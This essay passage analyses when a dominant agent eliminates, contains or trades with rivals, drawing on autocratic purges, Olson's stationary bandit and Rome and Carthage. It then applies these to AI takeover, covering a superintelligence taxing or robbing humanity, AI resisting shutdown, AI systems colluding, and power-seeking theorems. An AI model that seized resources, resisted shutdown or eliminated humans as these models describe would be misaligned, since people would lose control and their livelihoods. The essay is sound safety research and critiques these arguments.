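A dictator may also choose a form of purge that is less likely to provoke the survivors. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) studied 16 regimes between 1922 and 2020. It found that dictators were more likely to purge members of the regime's first generation, who have strong connections, and tended to imprison them rather than kill them. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of the Saudi prince Mohammed bin Nayef. His arrest in 2020 removed a rival of Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman without provoking the rest of the royal family to retaliate. Executing him might have provoked them, while leaving him free would have allowed him to return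 as a challenger.

### Whether purges keep rulers in power

Easton and Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d’état*, examined leaders who had survived a coup attempt. Authoritarian leaders who then purged their opponents stayed in power longer, and harsher purges were followed by even longer stays. Purges did not help democratic leaders stay in power. A failed coup is an unusually good time for a purge, because the plotters have revealed themselves and lost.

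Routine dismissals seem to have the opposite effect. Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, tracked the cabinets of 402 autocrats from 1967 to 2020. They separated ministers who left the cabinet for good from those who moved to another post or later returned. After allowing for other factors such as protests, failed coups and the type of regime, they estimated an autocrat's chance of losing power in a given year:

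| Change in the cabinet | Chance of losing power when it is rare | Chance when it is very common |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissals | 6.5% | 23.5% |
| Reshuffles | 12% | 4% |

When a ruler dismisses a minister, the others learn that they could be next. Where dismissals were common, coup attempts were more frequent and economic performance was worse, perhaps because frightened officials avoided decisions. A reshuffle breaks up a minister's base of support but leaves the minister with something to lose. Some rulers have relied on this form of containment for decades. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. He moved seven to other senior posts, and the eighth retired.

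Baturo and Olar found no such penalty for dismissals after failed coups, which fits Easton and Siverson's result. Removing people who have just tried to seize power seems much safer than dismissing ministers year after year.

None of these studies can fully separate the effect of a purge from the circumstances in which rulers choose to purge. Suppose safe and dangerous years are equally common, and a ruler has a 4% chance of losing power in a safe year and a 16% chance in a dangerous one, with or without a purge. If rulers purge in half of the safe years and a tenth of the dangerous ones, they lose power in 6% of the years with a purge and about 12% of the years without one. Comparing those two rates would wrongly suggest that purges halve the risk.

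This problem is most serious for findings that purges protect rulers. In *Double-Edged Swords* (2026), Sudduth reports that military purges within the past three years make a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely. Yet Sudduth's earlier work suggests that rulers carry out such purges when they are already fairly safe. Similarly, the leaders Easton and Siverson studied had just defeated a coup, and those who were able to carry out the harshest purges may have been the strongest to begin with.

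Baturo and Olar's result is harder to explain in this way. If rulers had mainly dismissed ministers when they felt safe, those who dismissed more should have been less likely to fall, yet they were more likely to. But rulers may instead dismiss ministers because their regime is in trouble. Baturo and Olar tried to rule this out by allowing for threats and for signs of a leader's strength, and accept that they cannot prove cause and effect.

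Another difficulty is that they count a minister who leaves and later returns as reshuffled, and a ruler who lasts longer has more time to bring ministers back. The main results still held when they counted all these departures as dismissals.

A firm that eliminates a competitor can hope that nobody takes its place, but a ruler who purges a general still needs somebody to command the army, and the new commander may become the next rival. Since 2022, Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Xi had himself promoted many of the senior officers purged in recent years. A new appointee usually has fewer allies than a long-serving general, so a purge may make the ruler safer for some years, but the ruler may then have to purge again.

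Repeated purges can also leave a ruler weaker against foreign enemies. Saddam Hussein routinely removed capable Iraqi officers in case they became rivals, and the army fought poorly against Iran as a result. When he realised that defeat could remove him from power, he began promoting officers on merit, and the army improved rapidly in 1987 and 1988.

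## What a surviving rival is worth

In the worked example at the start, removing the rival raised the dominant agent's income from 60 to 80 a period, and nothing of value was lost. Suppose instead that 15 of the original 60 came from trade with the rival. Success would then bring only 65 a period. With a one-in-five chance of failure, the average would be 56, less than the 60 the agent already has, so the attempt would not be worthwhile however patient the agent was. The same is true whenever the rival supplies 10 or more a period that the agent could not get elsewhere.

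Most obviously, a living rival can supply goods that the dominant agent can trade for or tax. It may also discover things the dominant agent would not, occupy a place that a more dangerous rival would otherwise take, or give the agent's supporters a reason to stay united.

### The stationary bandit

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed the people of his territory heavily but also used his army against bandits, including a large roving band under a leader known as White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred a thief who stayed to thieves who soon left.

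A roving bandit takes everything, since the next bandit would get whatever it left behind. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A stationary bandit keeps other thieves out and takes only a share, so people have a reason to work and save, and the bandit collects more in the long run.

Suppose the people of a territory would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1. A tax of 50% then brings in 25, 90% brings in 9, and 100% brings in nothing, so the ruler does best at 50%. At that rate the ruler also receives half of any increase in output, and so gains from a road or a canal if each unit spent on it raises output by more than 2. Olson calls this stake in the whole territory's output an encompassing interest.

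Rulers have a larger stake in the territory if they also earn their living there. In the same example, a ruling group that earned a third of the territory's income would do best with a tax of 25%, and a group that earned half would do best with no tax. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proved in general that a ruling majority with a large enough share of the market income takes nothing extra for itself.

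All this matters only if the ruler is patient. Suppose a ruler could seize everything for 100 this year, but people would then produce so little that he could take only 10 a year afterward. A moderate tax would bring in 40 every year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the tax is worth 400 and seizure 190, while at δ = 0.5 the tax is worth 80 and seizure 110. The two are worth the same at δ = 2/3. A ruler who expects to fall within the year has the incentives of a roving bandit, so Olson suggests that subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

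Patience favours coexistence here because the weaker party produces the prize. It favoured elimination in McBride and Skaperdas's model, where the prize stayed the same size whether or not the loser survived.

A patient ruler would like to promise never to seize anything, because subjects who believed the promise would invest more. But an absolute ruler can overrule any judge, so the promise is never fully credible. Even subjects who trust the present ruler have to worry about the next one.

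Rulers may also want things other than revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) questions whether dictators such as Stalin and Mao resembled profit-maximisers. Both ruled for decades and presided over famines that killed millions of the people whose output they took. Prosperity can also make a population stronger, so a ruler who fears revolt may prefer poorer, weaker subjects, even if they yield less tax.

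### How much victors take

*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) used a laboratory game with 206 participants to test how much winners leave losers when they can choose how much to take. In each round, two players received the same number of points and decided how many to spend on fighting. The rest became income. A player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spent on fighting, and the winner could take any part of the loser's income. If neither player spent anything on fighting, both kept all their points.

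In two versions of the game, losers could destroy their own income to keep it from the winner. When players met a new opponent in each round, the averages were as follows:

| What the loser could do | Points spent on fighting | Share of remaining income the winner took | Final earnings, as a share of starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 98% | 37% |
| Destroy income before seeing the winner's choice | 57% | 93% | 34% |
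| Destroy income after seeing the winner's choice | 46% | 65% | 47% |

Losers who had to act first destroyed about a third of their income, but winners still took nearly everything that was left. Winners held back much more when losers could respond to how much winners took. That threat also made victory less profitable, so players spent less on fighting and earned more overall.

A loser left with 35% of its income could carry out the threat only by destroying that 35% too, so one who cared only about money would accept the winner's terms. Many people punished greedy winners anyway. A rival guided more strictly by its own payoff would have less influence over the winner.

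Winners took somewhat less when they faced the same opponent for ten rounds. When losers could not destroy anything, winners took 81%, and 13 of the 38 pairs reached a lasting peace. Peace usually began after one player stopped spending on fighting. When a player did this in the early rounds, peace followed in 44% of cases if the winner took relatively little and in 6% if the winner took more. There were only 33 such cases, and winners who took little may have been more peaceful to begin with.

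The game did not test Olson's argument directly. Losers received a full set of new points in every round, so a greedy winner did not reduce the amount available to take later.

### Comparative advantage and its limit

A strong party can also gain by trading with a weak one, even if the strong party is better at producing everything. Suppose that in one day A can make 20 tools or grow 20 sacks of grain, while B can make 1 tool or grow 4 sacks. A gives up one tool for each sack it grows, while B gives up only a quarter of a tool. Because B gives up less, it has a comparative advantage in grain.

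If B sells its 4 sacks of grain for 2 tools, both gain. A would have had to give up 4 tools to grow the same grain, so it saves 2 tools a day. B would have needed two days to make the tools it gets for one day's grain.

But B also takes up land that A could use. If that land were worth 1 tool a day to A, A would still do better to keep trading. If it were worth 5, A would do better to remove B, provided that A did not lose too much in doing so. B could not change this by lowering its price, because even free grain would save A only 4 tools a day.

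Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade, but not that the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking the other's land, energy or materials. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's argument that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at every task, because the amount of AI would be limited. But Smith allows that if more energy means more computing, starving people to run more AI could be profitable.

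Horses had a similar problem once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work. That work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, so the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half, without anyone having to regard them as enemies.

### Would a superintelligence tax people or rob them?

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies Olson's argument to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and tries to acquire as many resources as it can. If people could punish theft and were better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI would buy what it needed. Thompson then considers the case of an AI too strong to punish.

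Several equally strong AI systems might each control a different area. If one took too much, people could move some of their production to an area where they would lose less. A patient AI would therefore take only a moderate amount, for the same reason as the ruler who could collect 40 a year or seize 100 and then get 10. This protection lasts only as long as the systems compete. They could collude, or the strongest could eliminate the others, with the added motive that people would then have nowhere else to go.

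A single AI with no competitors would be in the position of Olson's stationary bandit. Thompson expects it to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan, and so to tax people but leave them enough to keep producing. Some safety researchers have proposed designing AI systems to care only about the near future. On Thompson's view, this could backfire by making a powerful system more likely to take everything at once. But a system that can last indefinitely may still have a low δ if it expects a newer one to replace it soon.

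Even an AI with only one chance to steal might trade instead. Thompson bases this case on the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People who expect to be robbed produce only enough to live on, so a thief who wants more has to pay them before they produce it.

Suppose the AI could steal the little that people have, worth 5 to it, or use its time elsewhere for a gain of 20. If it pays people now for goods, it will gain 30 when they deliver them. It pays in advance if it weights the later gain by at least two thirds. People deliver because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

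This argument assumes that the AI wants goods people have yet to make, not the land they live on, and that it has no way to force them to work. Thompson considers slavery separately and argues that a patient owner would feed, heal and educate its slaves if this raised their output. A dominant agent that wants what others produce can therefore keep them alive in terrible conditions.

### When the weaker party has no leverage

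Mohseni doubts that usefulness will protect people for long. Mohseni argues that without leverage, meaning the ability to withhold something the AI needs or to make it worse off, people would stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cared about them.

In Mohseni's model, humanity and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI can produce at full capacity only if people receive enough to maintain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it depends on. Suppose it could produce 100 with their help and 60 without it. If it doesn't care about people, it will give up at most 40% of the resources to keep their help. Suppose also that AI lets people produce four times as much from the same resources, so that they need only 25% of the stock to live as well as before. Some division then benefits both sides. If the AI could produce 80 without help, it would give up at most 20%,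 which is less than people need, so no division would benefit both.

In this model, the fraction of the AI's output that depends on people matters, rather than the total. If the AI becomes ten times as productive both with and without human help, that fraction stays the same, so the change makes no difference.

Even when a good division is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power can keep most of the gain. It then has to give people only enough to keep them working or what they would have if the talks failed, whichever is more. Competition between AI systems could raise the price of human help, but only up to the value of that help. If several groups of people could supply the same thing, competition between them would push the price down.

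A rival that is of little use to the AI can still be worth sharing resources with if it can do damage. If the AI could produce 80 alone but a breakdown in relations would reduce that by 10, it would give up as much as 30% of the resources to avoid a breakdown. But the same damage matters less as the AI's output grows.

Mohseni compares this with partnerships in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of most complex organisms, have survived for more than a billion years because their hosts need them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs.

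An AI that cares about people could leave them a good share of its resources even if it no longer needed them. But systems that keep more for themselves may spread faster. Suppose a caring system leaves people 10% of its resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take away 30% of their resources, selfish systems lose 15% on average, which is more than the caring system gives up, so they do not spread. If monitors catch only a quarter of them, they lose 7.5% on average and gradually take over.

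Thompson and Mohseni differ mainly over whether people will keep producing more for an AI than it could get by using their resources itself. Thompson assumes that taxing people always brings in more than the AI could get after robbing them, and defends this by appealing to comparative advantage. In the earlier example, the tax brought in 40 a year, while after a seizure the AI could take only 10 a year. If machines could work the seized land and produce 50 a year, the AI would do better by seizing it, however patient it was. Mohseni assumes that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, but accepts that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing.

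The two also use different standards. Thompson asks whether an AI would take everything, while Mohseni asks whether people would be as well off as before. An AI that taxed a population heavily forever would not have taken everything, but it may have left people worse off. Mohseni agrees that an AI that needs nothing from people might leave them alone, if it also has no use for their resources.

### Rights that make trade possible

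In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law puts people and AI systems with conflicting goals in a prisoner's dilemma. A company can shut down or reprogram an AI it owns, so the AI has reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to disable it.

Suppose each side gets 50 if neither attacks and 20 if both do, while a lone attacker gets 70 and leaves the other with nothing. Without trade, both attack. Now suppose peace also allows trade worth 5 a year to each side, starting next year. At δ = 0.9, this trade is worth 45 today. Mutual peace brings each side 95, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

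To make such trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the contract and property rights that Goldstein also proposed, along with the right to sue for damage. Corporations already have all three. Courts could enforce many small agreements, such as one to exchange computing power for a cancer treatment. They could not enforce a contract between the two sides not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

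They think a right not to be shut down would do much less on its own, because it would benefit AI systems only at people's expense and people could not credibly promise to respect it forever. Property would also make ordinary punishment possible, because an AI with savings and plans has something to lose. A fine would do little to deter an AI that expects people to shut it down anyway.

Even with trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium in the numerical example, because a side that expects an attack gets 20 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. The peaceful outcome also depends on the value of the trade. If it were worth less than 20 in total, a side would again gain by attacking alone. As Mohseni points out, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which might need nothing from people. Their proposal is therefore most relevant while the two sides still depend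 on each other.

### A weak competitor that keeps out a strong one

A rival can be valuable even if it produces nothing the dominant agent wants. In some markets, the number of firms is fixed because each needs something like a broadcasting licence or a site in a port, so a newcomer can enter only by buying out an existing firm. Byford and Gans (2014) show in *Exit Deterrence* that an efficient firm in such a market may help an inefficient competitor stay in business so that a stronger firm cannot take the competitor's place.

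Suppose an efficient, dominant firm earns 60 a year if it competes hard and 55 if it keeps its prices higher. Its weak rival earns 10 a year in the first case and 22 in the second. If an efficient newcomer replaced the weak rival, the newcomer could earn 20 a year and the dominant firm would earn only 40.

If the dominant firm competes hard, the weak firm will gladly sell to the newcomer. Keeping prices higher costs the dominant firm 5 a year, but the weak firm then earns too much to sell, and the dominant firm avoids losing 20.

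The dominant firm must be patient enough to give up the extra 5. If it cut its prices this year and the weak firm sold out before next year, it would earn 60 this year and 40 a year after that. With these numbers, it does better to keep its prices high if δ is at least 0.25.

*Permission to Exist* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends the argument to markets where newcomers can build their own facilities but only two firms can survive. A third firm's entry starts a war of attrition, in which competitors lose money until one leaves. If the dominant firm is expected to keep its prices high for the weak firm but not for the newcomer, the weak firm has more to gain by holding out, and a newcomer that foresees this stays away.

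In both cases, some firm will occupy second place in the market, and the dominant firm can only influence which one. Dictators who fill important posts with loyal but less competent people make a similar choice. *Permission to Exist* also describes a different equilibrium, in which firms ignore past behaviour and an efficient newcomer replaces the weak firm. If the dominant firm could remove the weak firm and keep second place empty, it would have much less reason to protect the weak firm.

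### Rome without Carthage

Rome defeated Carthage in 201 BC and made it pay 200 talents of silver a year for fifty years. Soon after the last payment, the senate debated whether to destroy the city. Cato, an elder statesman who had visited Carthage and found it prosperous again, repeatedly urged Rome to destroy it. Scipio Nasica, another leading senator, wanted to spare it. Rome went to war in 149 BC, destroyed the city three years later and sold the survivors into slavery.

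According to the Greek biographer Plutarch, Nasica thought that Carthage was too weak to conquer Rome but too strong for the Romans to despise, so fear of it would keep them disciplined. Cato also worried about their discipline, but he thought that a dangerous enemy abroad was too great a risk for a people behaving recklessly at home. He wanted Rome to remove the threat and then correct its own faults.

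Later events seemed to prove Nasica right. In 133 BC, a group of senators and their supporters killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus, and over the following century Rome had a series of civil wars. The historian Sallust, who lived through some of them, blamed Rome's decline on the loss of its fear of Carthage.

But the evidence for Nasica's argument is late and partisan. The earliest surviving version comes from Diodorus, who wrote about a century after the debate and knew about the civil wars. Plutarch wrote about 250 years after it. Nasica's son led the attack on Gracchus, so the family's admirers had a reason to blame the violence on Rome's failure to follow the father's advice. Polybius lived at the time of the debate and knew the general who destroyed Carthage, but only parts of his account survive. In the surviving fragments, he mentions a dispute about foreign opinion but not Nasica's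 argument.

Even if Nasica made the argument, later events do not support it well. Rome still had frightening enemies after 146 BC. In 105 BC, migrating peoples from the north destroyed two Roman armies at Arausio in southern Gaul, yet political violence broke out again in Rome within five years.

Rome also kept some of Carthage's value. It turned the surrounding territory into a province and taxed it. The senate preserved some of the city's knowledge by ordering a Latin translation of a famous farming manual by the Carthaginian writer Mago. But a conqueror cannot acquire the discoveries its victims would have gone on to make.

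## How having several objectives changes the answer

The value of a surviving rival depends on what the dominant agent wants. Losing a defeated city's discoveries matters to a ruler who wants knowledge as well as safety, but not to one who cares only about safety. An agent with several aims has to decide how much of one to give up for another, and that decision can matter as much as the odds of winning a war.

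### Scoring elimination, containment and trade

Suppose a dominant state cares about security, wealth and knowledge, and scores each from 0 to 10. It can eliminate its one rival, contain it or trade with it.

| Option | Security | Wealth | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Contain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Trade | 5 | 8 | 8 |

Each row is an outcome vector, a list of one score per objective. All three options lie on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another lowers the score on at least one objective. A half-hearted blockade that scored (5, 6, 5) would not be on the front, since containment is at least as good on every objective and better on two. The state can reject the blockade without deciding how much each objective matters, but it needs a further rule to choose among the other three options.

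The most common rule is to give each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and pick the option with the highest weighted total. Let w be the weight on security, and let wealth and knowledge share the rest equally. Elimination then scores 3.5 + 5.5w and trade scores 8 − 3w, so elimination scores higher if w is above about 0.53, which is more than the weight on wealth and knowledge combined. These weights are meaningful only for the scales used to score the objectives. If the state scored security from 0 to 100 instead, the same weight would count for ten times as much.

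Containment scores 6 whatever the weights are, and another option always scores higher. Even where elimination and trade tie, both score about 6.4. A lottery that picks elimination one time in three and trade the rest of the time would average about 6.3 for security, 6.7 for wealth and 6.3 for knowledge. All three are above 6, so the lottery's weighted total beats containment's under any weights. That total is an average of the totals for elimination and trade, so at least one of them must beat containment too.

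A state could instead judge each option by its lowest score, which is 3 for elimination, 6 for containment and 5 for trade. This worst-case rule picks containment. It suits objectives that cannot make up for one another, as when no amount of learning would compensate a country for being defenceless. A state that applies the rule to final results prefers containment to the lottery, because its lowest score after the lottery will be either 3 or 5. The state also cannot average the scores of elimination and trade by alternating between them, since it can eliminate the rival only once.

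Under a priority ordering, a state ranks its objectives and uses the lower ones only to break ties. It chooses elimination if it puts security first, and trade if it puts wealth or knowledge first. The rule is extreme, because a state that puts security first would give up all its wealth and knowledge to raise its security from 9 to 9.1.

### The argument that many aims favour elimination

Some writers think power is useful for almost any aim, and that an agent therefore has reason to seek it however it weighs its aims. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would have reason to preserve themselves, protect their goals and gather resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents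 will probably pursue them. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π could use more computers. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow quotes Bostrom's further conclusion that such an AI would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, "if possible, to eliminate potential threats".

Applied to any dominant agent, the argument has six steps:

1. Most aims need resources and freedom from interference.
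2. An agent with more aims has more uses for both.
3. Rivals hold resources and can interfere.
4. Eliminating rivals would therefore serve most of the agent's aims.
5. The agent can do it for less than it would gain.
6. No other use of its strength would serve its aims better.

A ruler who wants to build temples, feed the people and found a dynasty needs land and revenue for each goal, and a hostile neighbour threatens all three. The claims about resources and interference are plausible for most rulers and firms, and formal work supports them more than the others. The claims about cost and alternatives are much harder to establish.

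Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe divided into separate regions. An agent acts in each region, gains or uses up resources there, and can spend those gains in other regions. Suppose the agent does not care what happens in one region, perhaps the one where its rival lives. If it can take resources from that region without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes something from the region.

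This still holds if the agent cares about the region a little. If the resources would add 10 to the value it gets from its other aims, and the worst it could do to the region would subtract 4, it takes them. If the worst would subtract 12, the theorem no longer guarantees that it takes them.

An agent may also interfere with a region it cares about. In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible, though it may value them more in some regions than in others. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It destroys almost everything in a region it does not care about, provided there are enough zeros to change elsewhere. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one zero. Similarly, a ruler who cares whether the neighbours share the true faith has an extra reason to conquer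 them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two hopeful predictions about powerful AI. Some people expect it to ignore humanity because space contains far more energy than the Earth, but an agent can take both. Others expect it to cooperate because trade is useful for most goals. In the model, the agent trades only as long as trade brings in more than force would.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result depends heavily on the condition that taking the resources causes no lasting net loss, which a war that uses up more than it brings in does not meet. They acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the dominant agent can predict how they will react. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that their result depends on a judgement about trade-offs rather than on instrumental convergence. The agent takes the resources because it values what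 it can achieve with them more than what it destroys, so its choice again depends on the weights it gives its objectives.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice of nine, and each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. The single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the nine is worth 0.9. The second door is the better choice nine times out of ten.

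Their theorems generalise this example. If one position offers all the options of another, apart from a change of labels, it gives at least as much power for most goals. Under some further conditions, moving towards it is also more likely to be optimal. "Most" here means that if we swap the values among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the position with more options as favour the other. An agent has no options left after its operators shut it down, so most goals in this sense favour avoiding shutdown.

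The theorems do not show that an agent should eliminate its rivals. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

### Agents with unrelated goals

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, simulated two agents that share a maze of 31 cells. Each agent has its own randomly drawn rewards, which depend on where both agents stand. The weaker agent, which represents humanity, learns its behavior first and then keeps it fixed. The stronger agent, which represents a powerful AI, then learns the best response. Harris repeated this for many pairs of unrelated goals and measured how well each agent could do, on average, from every pair of positions.

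Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. The weaker agent did worse when the stronger one stood at a junction with many paths. The weaker agent's position hardly affected how well the stronger one did, apparently because the stronger agent could already exploit the weaker one's fixed behaviour.

Harris then prevented the agents from sharing a cell, so that each could block the other's way. This reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both did better by keeping their distance, but increased it between far-sighted agents. The stronger far-sighted agent now did best where it could trap the weaker one in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris raised the discount factor.

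The simulations support the claim that unrelated aims can be enough to cause conflict, and that patience can make it worse. They are much weaker evidence about elimination, because the stronger agent could not destroy the weaker one, and trapping it in a corridor is a form of containment. The weaker agent could not adapt, bargain or retaliate, and it had nothing to sell. Harris considers the set-up a useful model of a world in which AI is already far ahead of people, but not of the transition to it. The published results are a few examples from hundreds of experiments, and Harris does not present them as a systematic study.

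Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, ran a broader set of simulations with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The assistant moves boxes around a grid to increase the user's influence, meaning how much the user's actions affect what happens later. Compared with a reference assistant that did not favour the user, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the set-up.

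The assistant's objective left out the bystander's influence, so any harm to the bystander was a side effect. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and on the same grids the frequency of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective. Adding a second objective can protect the bystander. Suppose a move would add 3 to the user's influence and take 5 from the bystander's. An assistant that counts only the user's influence would make the move. It would refuse if it also gave the bystander's influence more than 60% of the weight it gave the user's.

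### Whether elimination is the best use of power

Power can be useful to an agent even if removing a particular rival is a poor way to get it. Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to make a billion, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail.

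Suppose a state has 50 to spend, which is enough either to conquer a neighbour, for land worth 80, or to drain its own marshes, for land worth 100. Both would make it more powerful, but the marshes are the better investment, so it leaves the neighbour alone. Next year, however, it may have another 50 and no marshes left to drain. A better use of power may therefore only postpone the conquest, which is the same point Benson-Tilsen and Soares make about energy in space. The neighbour is safe in the long run only if conquering it would cost the state more than it gained, counting everything of value that the state would lose with the neighbour.

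Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are random, so that no outcome is more likely to please it than any other. In a one-off choice, this agent is equally likely to prefer sparing a rival or eliminating it. But Gallow finds that such agents are somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results and options that leave them more choices later. In many simple decisions, they are also more likely to keep their present desires than to change them.

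None of these tendencies clearly favours elimination. The result of a war depends on how the rival responds, which may be hard to predict. A rival might cut off some of the agent's future choices, but dealing with other agents also creates choices, so a world without them could offer fewer. A rival might also threaten some of the things the agent wants and help it get others. A preference for more choices can also conflict with safety. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is more likely to play Russian roulette than to take a safe option that ends the game, because each time it survives it gets to choose again.

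Few rulers, firms or AI systems have random desires, though. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that we can reach stronger conclusions by assuming more about an agent's surroundings. If people keep destroying AI systems, replacing them and taking what they produce, those systems have more reason to seek power than Gallow's agent with random desires, and so does a king whose neighbours keep invading.

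Thorstad's objection applies to agents with several aims. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people. One therefore has to show that an agent wants power enough to accept everything it would destroy to get it, and not just that power would help it.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to a similar point about states, that one seeking power may still give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. They add that peace between states also relies on deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable strength. A much weaker rival may have little protection except the stronger side's scruples, which some agents lack. Having several aims does not necessarily help, since a ruler who wants palaces, monuments and a large army may have no reason to spare his neighbours.

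Thorstad also questions whether counting options can predict behaviour. Suppose designers replaced an AI's single "off" state with a large network of harmless states in which it could only count sheep. If the network were large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem would imply that most goals favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably notice that all these states are much the same, so we could predict little about its behaviour from the number of options. Similarly, a conqueror who acquires a thousand deserted villages may have no reason to go to any of them.

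In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any set of aims would prefer one position to another if the first lets it do everything it could do in the second and also extends its abilities in every direction. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown aims is more likely to choose.

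The proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. With the first kind, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. With the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving about 8% for each of the others. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first kind, because it can then avoid the disaster for certain. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Eliminating a rival may likewise rule out a disaster, while trading with it may give the agent a chance at a very valuable outcome, so which of these makes the agent more powerful depends on what it wants.

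The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any aims would prefer to have such power, but they may still not pursue it if that would mean sacrificing too much or if their other prospects are already very good. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many strong parties, where nobody can hope for so much power, the usefulness of power may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will do.

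Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict over power arises when people want different things and will not give way. A rival can by definition block something the dominant agent wants, so the two are at least partly in conflict. But the agent may only need to stop the rival from blocking that one thing, and containment or a bargain might be enough to do that.

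### Whether an added aim helps or hurts

The example with three objectives scores elimination 4 points higher than trade for security, 4 lower for wealth and 5 lower for knowledge. Elimination beats trade if the weighted sum of these differences is positive. The number of objectives does not appear in this condition.

Suppose all objectives count equally. A state that cares only about security chooses elimination over trade, by 9 points to 5. If it also cares about wealth, the two options tie at 13. If it cares about knowledge as well, trade wins by 21 to 16. But if its third aim were instead control of a disputed river, on which elimination scored 9 and trade 5, elimination would win by 22 to 18. The state has three aims in both cases, so the answer depends on which aims it has and not just on how many.

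The number of aims does matter if most of them favour the same option. Suppose each aim independently has a 60% chance of favouring elimination by one point, and otherwise favours trade by one point. Elimination's chance of coming out ahead then rises with the number of aims, but if each aim has only a 40% chance of favouring elimination, it falls:

| Number of aims | Each aim 60% likely to favour elimination | Each aim 40% likely |
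|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

At exactly 50%, adding any even number of aims to the first makes no difference. Having many aims therefore makes the agent more likely to choose whatever its typical aim favours, but does not determine what that is. Anyone who argues that an agent with many aims should eliminate its rivals has to show that its typical aim benefits from eliminating them. This may be true of aims that need land, energy or safety from attack. It is less likely to be true of aims that need trade or discovery, and it is false of any aim that includes the rival's welfare.

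Many real aims rely on the same few things, so they are not independent. If a ruler's temples, armies and granaries all depend on one river valley that a rival controls, together they give the ruler a single reason to attack, stronger than any one of them would give alone. If they all depend on the rival's timber, the ruler has one strong reason not to attack. A hundred such aims may be no better a guide to whether to attack than a handful of independent ones.

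### Choices that cannot be undone

An agent may not know how it will weigh its aims in future. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, whether to irreversibly develop a natural area when people may later learn more about its value. They showed that preserving the area has an extra benefit, a form of option value, even for someone who does not mind risk, because it leaves the decision open. Eliminating a rival is also irreversible, while a state that trades with its rival this year may still be able to attack it next year.

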